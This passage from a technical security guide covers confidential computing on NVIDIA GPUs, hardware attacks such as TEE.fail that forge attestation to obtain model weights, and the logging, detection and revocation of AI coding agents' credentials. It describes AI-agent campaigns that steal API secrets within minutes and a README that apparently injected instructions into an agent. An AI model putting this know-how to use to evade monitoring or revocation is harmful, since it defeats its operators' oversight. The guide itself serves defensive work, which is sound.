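Native support comes in two forms. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt the data, and the CPU just passes the encrypted files along. That leaves very little software to trust, but the accelerator has to fetch the keys and do all the processing. In the other, a protected environment on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. This lets existing programs run almost unchanged. NVIDIA's GPUs work this way, which is why Halden has to check two reports.

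With bridging, the hardware or the hypervisor allows only the protected CPU environment to use the accelerator. A simpler version treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected environment, but then its entire operating system must be trustworthy. In both versions, data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. They also say the accelerator still needs memory encryption, isolation between its programs, and a way to turn off debugging.

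Bridging is still worthwhile when a company mainly wants to keep out other customers and ordinary administrators. It gives little protection against someone who can attach equipment to the link between the CPU and the accelerator.

### NVIDIA's generations and other accelerators

NVIDIA's confidential mode works on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and Red Hat (2026) wrote in May that support for Rubin would come later. NVIDIA has since begun selling Rubin, so a buyer should ask which driver and firmware versions support the mode on Rubin before relying on it.

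*Confidential LLM Inference*, a September 2025 comparison of CPU and GPU protection, found that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but not its own memory or its NVLink connections, which link GPUs directly to each other. The paper reports that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. NVIDIA regards the H100's memory as safe against common physical tools because it sits in the same package as the processor.

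The NVLink gap matters for Moe's usual evaluation, which uses four GPUs. On Hopper, the GPUs can either send their data through the protected CPU environment, which is slower, or use Protected PCIe mode. That mode assigns a group of GPUs to one confidential virtual machine but, according to NVIDIA's software repository, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so the customer would have to trust the people with physical access to the server. Blackwell is the better choice for jobs that need several GPUs.

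Buyers also have to check which GPU configurations a given driver supports. In its release notes for the 580 driver, NVIDIA describes a Hopper mode that assigns one GPU to each confidential virtual machine and allows several such machines on one server. The notes also list single-GPU use of the B200, a Blackwell model.

*Confidential LLM Inference* described Hopper as the only accelerator with a trusted execution environment then entering large-scale use. A cloud company's confidential virtual machines do not necessarily cover the Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips or AMD accelerators that its customers use. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, protects virtual machines on AMD's CPUs. Amazon designed its Nitro System to keep its own staff out of customers' machines, and a third party has reviewed it, but that isn't the same as a signed report from a Trainium chip. Halden would ask each manufacturer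 whether the chip has its own key and signs its own measurements, and whether it encrypts its memory and every link that carries weights.

### The cost in speed

The most detailed independent measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai rather than NVIDIA, though their company probably benefits if customers think the cost is low. They ran the same work with confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX:

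| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with standard serving software | 1 | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 16 to 64 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with patched software | 1 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
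| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 256 tokens | 8 | 32 | About 14% |
| Two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters, in training | 8 | Not applicable | 10% to 13% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Each row was measured with different software, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Most of the eight-GPU results came from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points.

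The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the single-GPU cost comes from commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid tested this explanation on Qwen3.5-9B, serving eight requests at once with the program vLLM, which sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

```
extra time per step = 185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 ms
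measured:  4.5 ms per step without confidential mode
           6.8 ms per step with it
```

Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. With more requests at once, each step takes longer, so the fixed delay matters less. Software can also send the commands in bundles, and in a synthetic test, full bundling reduced the slowdown to 4%.

The 34% to 39% loss on Qwen3-8B had a related cause. Standard serving software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish until a patch moved the copying to a separate worker. With several GPUs, the main remaining source of slowdown is encrypting the data they exchange, which explains why four GPUs lost less than eight.

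Copying data from the CPU to the GPU was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6. NVIDIA's figure for the H100 is about 4 GB a second. The slowdown mostly affects loading. The route planner's 2 GB of weights would take about half a second longer to load.

The low figures in the table agree with NVIDIA's, which Asad and Grunseid cite as a separate result. Earlier work on the H100 suggests the same causes. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that found transfers between the CPU and GPU were an important source of delay, and another that found switching between models took longer in confidential mode.

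If Moe's evaluation slowed down as much as the training runs did, a 30-minute job would take about 35 minutes. That small delay is worth it to protect a customer's data, but Halden should measure its own job, because a route planner may send many small commands, which could slow it down more.

### Attacks with access to the hardware

A confidential virtual machine stores its memory in chips separate from the CPU. An attacker who can open the server can put a device called an interposer between the CPU and these chips to record or manipulate the traffic. The CPU encrypts that traffic, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data written to the same memory address produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who recognises repeated values can sometimes work out secret keys.

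In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) stated that Battering RAM and WireTap were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory. The WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, then extended their work to current DDR5 memory with *TEE.fail*, which affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. According to CyberInsider, the researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components.

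Researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases these included the secret key that a fully updated CPU uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker with that key can forge a CPU report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist.

SecurityWeek notes that a stolen CPU key also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. In Halden's case, the attacker would use the stolen key to forge a CPU report that lists the approved image but contains the attacker's own public key. The attacker would submit it with a report from a genuine GPU, and the key server would encrypt the decryption keys with the attacker's public key. An attacker therefore doesn't have to defeat both manufacturers' security, even when there are two verifiers.

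Intel says its protection is not designed to prevent physical attacks of this type, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans mitigations. Their position is defensible for a machine in a guarded building, but some customers need more protection. RAND's two highest security levels call for trusted execution environments that resist physical attack, and these CPUs do not meet that requirement.

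The protection that remains depends on who can touch the machine:

| Where the job runs | Protection after TEE.fail |
|---|---|
| Halden's own server room | Still works against remote attackers and administrators who can't enter the room |
| A large cloud company's guarded data centre | Works against other customers and remote administrators, but relies on the company to control who handles its servers |
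| A small provider that Halden knows little about | Weak against the provider itself |
| A customer's or competitor's premises | Weak against the owner, who can work on the machine unobserved |

Even a customer of a well-guarded data centre can be at risk, because a forged report can come from elsewhere. If Halden's key server accepted reports from any genuine Intel CPU, an attacker could extract the key from a server at home and use it to request the weights. The list of rented hosts in Halden's policy is meant to stop this, but it works only if the cloud company gives Halden reliable identifiers for its machines.

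Other attacks need only software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which broke part of SEV-SNP in 2023, and the TDXdown and Heckler attacks on TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed that a weakness in AMD's method for checking processor updates could let someone load a malicious one. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the key server should reject outdated CPU firmware as well as outdated GPU drivers.

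### Dependence on the manufacturer

Every check of the H100 ultimately relies on NVIDIA, which certifies the GPU's key, signs its firmware and decides which measurements count as correct. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes separate services for storing the reference values, verifying reports and checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Each driver and firmware version has its own reference file. The IETF's wiki gives `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` as an example.

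NVIDIA presents its central store of reference values as an advantage because an attacker who takes over a customer's systems can't alter those values. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its verification service also runs in a trusted execution environment. This helps protect the service from the company that hosts it, but NVIDIA still writes the software and controls the keys. If someone stole NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys, or a government forced the company to use them, an imitation GPU could pass every check Halden makes. Reports from Intel's CPUs depend on Intel in the same way.

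If every job needs a fresh result from NVIDIA's service, an outage stops new jobs from getting their keys. Halden could verify the reports with NVIDIA's software on its own server, but it would have to keep the reference values, certificates and revocation lists up to date. If an attacker kept an old revocation list in place, Halden might accept a GPU that NVIDIA had revoked. Halden could store recent copies of this data for use during an outage, and refuse all releases once the copies are more than a day old.

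### Verifying where a chip is

Governments want to use similar mechanisms to find out whether exported chips have ended up where export rules forbid them. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs it and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

```
maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2
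6 milliseconds:    300 km per ms × 6 ms / 2 = 900 km
```

If a server in Singapore gets a validly signed reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because it could result from distance, a busy network or the time the chip takes to sign. The method also fails if someone has copied the chip's private key to a computer near the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s.

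The United States doesn't yet require this by law. A House committee approved a bill on the subject by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location pings as the options.

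The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. On 30 November the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Location checks therefore seem technically possible, although this doesn't show how well they would work against a determined smuggler.

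Critics also worry that a tracking mechanism could be used to spy on customers or disable their chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, points to a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause doesn't forbid manufacturers from adding either voluntarily. Another objection is that the bill could make compliance more expensive for NVIDIA, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill is too weak, although she disclaims any legal expertise. The bill allows periodic inspections as an alternative to pings, and an owner who can predict an inspection can move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive.

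## Detecting misuse and withdrawing access

The key server refused `rent-12` before any data left Halden. A thief who copies a credential Halden has already issued is harder to stop, because Halden first has to notice the misuse, and then every service has to stop accepting the credential.

### What a log entry must contain

When the scheduler accepted Moe's evaluation, it wrote this entry:

```
{
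  "time": "2026-10-07T09:04:00Z",
  "request_id": "req-5c19",
  "task": "task-8841",
  "agent": "spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent",
  "container": "copy-2",
  "user": "imoe",
  "token_id": "job-token-7f3c0192",
  "action": "submitJob",
  "resource": "queue/evaluation",
  "details": "eval/run.py, commit 7be2d15, 4 GPUs",
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy": "coding-agent-tasks, version 14",
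  "result": "job 8841 started"
}
```

Kasselman and colleagues require a log to record the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. They also require any risk assessment that affected the decision, and every revocation with its cause. Halden adds the result, because a permitted request can still fail, and the policy version, because the rules may have changed by the time someone investigates.

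The log entry contains the token's identifier but never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the token. The identifier is enough for an investigator to find every request made with a stolen token. If a token has no identifier, the service can log a hash of it instead.

Suppose the security team investigates the request for `licence-check.sh` that the scheduler denied at 09:05. A search for `task-8841` shows that the same container had read the contractor's README half a minute earlier. This makes the README the likely cause, but the team would need the saved prompt and the model's output to confirm it. Halden keeps those in a separate store that fewer people can read, because prompts can contain confidential code and passwords.

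Each service writes its own log entries, since a compromised agent could falsify a log it kept itself. Kasselman and colleagues also require tamper-evident records. Halden's services include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. They also send the entries immediately to a separate server, because an attacker who controlled the whole log could recompute the chain.

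A company should find out before an incident whether its logs cover reads of secrets. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed that an outsider could have run administrative operations, including reading secrets, on some customers' instances of its Azure API Management service. TobyG (2026) concluded in *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* that most customers' logs could not show whether anyone had read their secrets, because the attackers' most likely route left no record in those logs.

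### Why misuse resembles ordinary work

`coding-agent` makes 300 calls a day for each of Halden's forty engineers, or 12,000 calls a day in total. The number of calls may vary from three for one task to four hundred for the next. A detector that wrongly flagged one normal call in a thousand would raise 12 false alarms a day, or 240 in a month of twenty working days. If real misuse happened once that month, the team would probably have stopped reading the alarms by then. METR's researchers, who were used to heavy traffic from their own evaluations, overlooked three weeks of theft.

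An attacker with a stolen credential can log in just as its owner would. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* notes that the traffic looks like normal application activity, so alarms designed to detect repeated failed logins don't go off.

Attacks run by AI agents have a recognisable pattern. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft considers bursts of varied, unusual requests from one source the best sign of ARTEX, the attack framework whose agents Amazon recorded stealing API keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports similar advice from Microsoft, to look for failed attempts followed quickly by a different method while other activity continues. But `coding-agent` does much the same when a test fails and it tries several fixes, so these signs are more useful on a server that no agent should be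 using.

For `coding-agent`, Halden gets better evidence from events that its normal work never produces:

- The same token identifier arrives from two different networks.
- The agent tries to create a key, an account or a new permission.
- Someone uses a decoy credential that Halden planted in an old commit.

Decoys are likely to attract the kind of agent Halden worries about. Help Net Security describes a test in which GitGuardian researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository containing nine credentials. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight, including one that a developer had deleted in the next commit. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test shows only that such agents find secrets quickly.

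A program has to respond to these events because a person would take too long, but an automatic shutdown after a false alarm disrupts legitimate work. Kasselman and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as reducing the agent's privileges or checking the policy again before letting it continue. If Halden's detector picks up an unusual burst of calls, Halden could automatically suspend job submissions and ask Moe what the agent is doing. If someone uses a decoy, Halden's system should block the source immediately.

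### How services learn that access has ended

The simplest way to end access is to let the credential expire, because the service does not have to contact anyone. Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. This works only if the issuer refuses to renew the credential, and even then access cannot be ended before the credential expires.

With token introspection, the service instead sends each token to the authorization server and asks whether it is still valid. After a revocation, the answer is:

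```
{ "active": false }
```

If a service checks the token with the authorization server on every request, revocation takes effect on the next request. But each request has to wait for that server, and an outage there stops all work. Many services therefore reuse an answer for a minute or so, during which they still accept a revoked token.

A revocation list lets services check for revoked tokens without calling the authorization server on each request. The server publishes the identifiers of revoked tokens, and each service downloads the list at intervals, perhaps every 30 seconds. The server can remove an identifier once the token would have expired anyway, so the list stays short if tokens last only ten minutes.

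In 2025, the OpenID Foundation approved three specifications that let one service notify others of security events, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) delivers the events between systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about login sessions, and RISC covers changes to the security of accounts. The OpenID Foundation says CAEP's events can apply to "human or robotic users", so they can cover agents.

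If Halden disabled `coding-agent` at 09:06, its authorization server would send the scheduler a signed message with this content:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.halden.example",
  "aud": "https://scheduler.halden.example",
  "iat": 1791363960,
  "jti": "event-20c7",
  "txn": "disable-311",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "uri",
    "uri": "spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent"
  },
  "events": {
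    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791363960,
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Token used from unknown network" }
    }
  }
}
```

The event type and reason fields come from the CAEP specification (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Halden's three production copies share one identity, so this message stops all of them.

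The sender can push these messages or the receiver can poll for them, according to slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. Pushing is faster, but a message may not arrive if the receiver is offline.

A signal does not revoke anything by itself. SGNL, which sells software for this purpose, explains that each service can set its own policy for responding. A service might end the session or only ask the user to log in again. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter and says that a service that receives a revocation must stop using cached decisions or tokens that are no longer valid.

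Halden also has to ask each supplier which events its product handles. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, but does not require every product to support all three. CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* describes Microsoft's similarly named system as different from the open standard.

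### How long a stolen credential works

If a service checks a token locally, using only its signature and expiry time, a thief can use a copy until the token expires. If the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life, half of that life remains on average.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left | Longest time left | Chance that at least five minutes remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for the data service | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 0% |
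| The agent's access token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| A one-hour token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 92% |
| The `roads-api` key | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | Over 99.99% |

These averages depend on when the theft happens. An attacker watching the program can copy each token as soon as it arrives and use it for its full lifetime, while one who finds an old log file will get mostly expired tokens. The figures for the 90-day key also assume that someone deletes it on time.

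SPIRE replaces the agent's one-hour certificate after about 30 minutes, so a certificate stolen while in use has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. If SPIRE replaced it only at expiry, the average would be 30. Tolerance for inaccurate clocks also gives a thief more time. If the scheduler accepted tokens for five minutes after expiry, a stolen ten-minute token would work for ten minutes on average instead of five.

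If Halden can revoke tokens, a stolen one stops working at whichever comes first:

```
time the token still works = the smaller of
    time left before expiry
    detection time + signal delay + cache time
```

Suppose the scheduler polls for revocation signals every 30 seconds and caches its decisions for 60 seconds. On average, a signal takes 15 seconds to arrive and a cached decision lasts another 30, so revocation takes effect 45 seconds after someone orders it. The maximum delay is 90 seconds. If the scheduler cleared its cache when the signal arrived, the average would fall to 15 seconds and the maximum to 30.

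Detection usually takes much longer than this. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to notice the theft and decide what to do, and revocation takes one more. For a token with lifetime `L` and a total response time `R` no longer than `L`, the average is:

```
average = R − R² / (2 × L)
        = 16 − 256 / 120  ≈ 13.9 minutes    (one-hour token)
```

Revocation therefore cuts the average time an attacker can use a stolen one-hour token from 30 minutes to about 14. For the 90-day key, it cuts the average from 45 days to 16 minutes. It makes no difference for a ten-minute token, which always expires before the analyst acts.

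### Microsoft's five-minute case

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported on 5 November that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which let whoever holds them log in as an application. Jones's *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026) reported that from 28 October researchers saw logins to several organisations from a single network address, made with stolen secrets that were still valid.

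Help Net Security describes the fastest reported theft, in which an AI agent searched public code, found an application's secret, and logged in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. One batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

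Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was one observed case, not an average. The accounts differ on the tool. Help Net Security places the case in the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. A second case suggests the speed was not a fluke. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers using another framework, CyberStrikeAI, queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after Microsoft's first sign of their activity. Microsoft did not conclude that the AI had worked entirely on its own.

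A five-minute theft would usually finish before a one-hour token expired, and half the time before a ten-minute token did. Shorter tokens would not have helped against this attacker anyway, because anyone holding an application secret can log in again and get a new token whenever the old one expires. A security team that answered every alert within five minutes might also have been too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* raises this problem in arguing that the service holding the data should refuse unauthorised requests itself.

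Controls act quickly enough if they are already in place when the first request arrives. With federation, the application has no secret to leak. A vault that accepts requests only from the company's network rejects a copied secret used elsewhere, and proof of possession makes a copied token useless. If the application has no permission to read the vault, a valid login does not expose the vault's contents. An automatic block can also work if it takes effect within seconds, but it may let the first few requests through.

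The other controls limit later damage. An analyst's revocation, a one-hour expiry or a 90-day key replacement stops an attacker from returning, and a spending cap limits the bill. The company can use logs to identify which of the vault's secrets it has to replace. Many attacks are slower, however. Help Net Security cites an FBI alert in which some attackers took up to three hours to gain privileged access, long enough for a prompt revocation to stop them.

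Revoking the leaked secret may not end an attacker's access. In an earlier case that Microsoft (2026) described in May, an intruder who had taken over employees' accounts tried to add new credentials to an application's account but lacked permission. If the attempt had succeeded, the intruder would still have had a way in after the employees' accounts were blocked. After any revocation, Halden should look for keys, accounts and permissions that the attacker may have created using the stolen identity.

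### Acceptance tests

A reviewer can check most of these controls with seven tests. Halden runs them against each service separately and allows its own services 60 seconds to enforce a revocation.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Expired token | Sends a token that expired longer ago than the permitted clock difference | 401 error, and no job starts |
| Wrong audience | Sends the scheduler a valid token for the repository server | 401 error |
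| Invalid signature | Changes one character in a token's claims, then tries a token with no signature | 401 error both times |
| Another user's resource | Uses Moe's token to request a repository that the agent may read but she may not | 403 error, or 404 if the server hides the repository's existence |
| Authentication service unavailable | Blocks the connection to the authorization server | No new tokens; services that use introspection return a 503 error; services that check locally accept existing tokens only until they expire |
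| Agent disabled mid-task | Disables `coding-agent` while job 8841 is running | No new tokens; services refuse the agent within 60 seconds; the scheduler cancels the job |
| Sub-agent left running | Revokes `coding-agent` while `log-reader` is still working for it | Services refuse `log-reader` for that task within 60 seconds |

Before each test, the reviewer sends a valid request and confirms that it succeeds. Otherwise, a broken service would pass every test. The reviewer also checks that each refusal appears in the log without the token, and that the service marks the claims in a forged token as unverified.

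The outage test fails if the agent keeps working because its software has switched to an old API key. This is the most dangerous result because it can be mistaken for success. Services that cache introspection answers may keep accepting requests briefly, so the reviewer waits for the cache to expire before expecting the 503 error.

The last two tests often find problems that identity checks cannot fix. Job 8841 runs under its own account, `eval-job`, so blocking the agent does not stop the job. The scheduler has to track which task started the job and cancel the job separately.

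Blocking `coding-agent` also leaves its sub-agent `log-reader` with a valid certificate and any tokens it has already obtained by exchange. Halden therefore has the authorization server put the task number in every token, including exchanged ones, and sends the services a signal that ends the whole task. A service that ignores task numbers will keep accepting the sub-agent's token, and so fail this test, until the token expires.

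### Timing a revocation drill

Passing these tests on one service shows nothing about how quickly the others respond. Halden measures that with a drill:

1. The security team lists every service that accepts the agent's credentials, including outside suppliers and services that the agent reaches through another tool.
2. It creates `drill-agent`, which has the same kinds of permission as `coding-agent` but can reach only test data. It synchronises the clocks on all the systems involved.
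3. One program sends a harmless request to every service each second, using credentials issued before the drill. A second program does the same but renews its credentials whenever it can.
4. At a recorded time, an administrator disables `drill-agent` by the normal procedure.
5. Both programs keep sending requests until the longest-lived token has expired.
6. For each service, the team subtracts the time of the administrator's command from the time of the last successful request.

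In a test of whether access has been withdrawn, the last request that succeeds matters more than the first one refused. If the scheduler runs on three servers and one misses the revocation signal, an attacker can keep trying until a request reaches that server. A second program checks that disabling the agent also stops it from renewing its credentials.

The `txn` value in the signal helps the team match its log entries. An OpenID Foundation post describes using it to link events with the same underlying cause. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists a free website for testing senders and receivers, which the team can use for a first trial of the signals alone.

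Halden's first drill might produce these results:

| Service | Last success after the command | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 3 seconds | Pushed signal | None |
| Repository server | 52 seconds | Cached introspection answer | Clear the cache when a signal arrives |
| Data service | 58 seconds | Exchanged token checked locally | None, because it is within the limit |
| Model service | 7 minutes | Access token worked until it expired | Shorten the lifetime in the federation rule |
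| Issue tracker | 41 minutes | The supplier ignores the signals | Ask for shorter tokens, or route calls through a gateway that can block them |
| Road-data supplier | Still working after an hour | Nobody revoked the static key | Add the key to the shutdown procedure |

Overall, Halden failed to withdraw the agent's access, even though its scheduler responded in three seconds. Averaging the response times would hide this failure.

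A single drill can also produce a misleadingly good result by chance. If the issue tracker's token had been about to expire, the tracker would have appeared to respond quickly. Halden repeats the drill at different points in the tokens' lifetimes, and once with a signal receiver switched off.

These drills start when the administrator gives the command, so they don't test detection. To test it, a colleague copies one of `drill-agent`'s credentials to an outside machine twice a year and uses it without telling the analysts on duty. The time from the first outside request to the last successful one is the figure to compare with Microsoft's five minutes.
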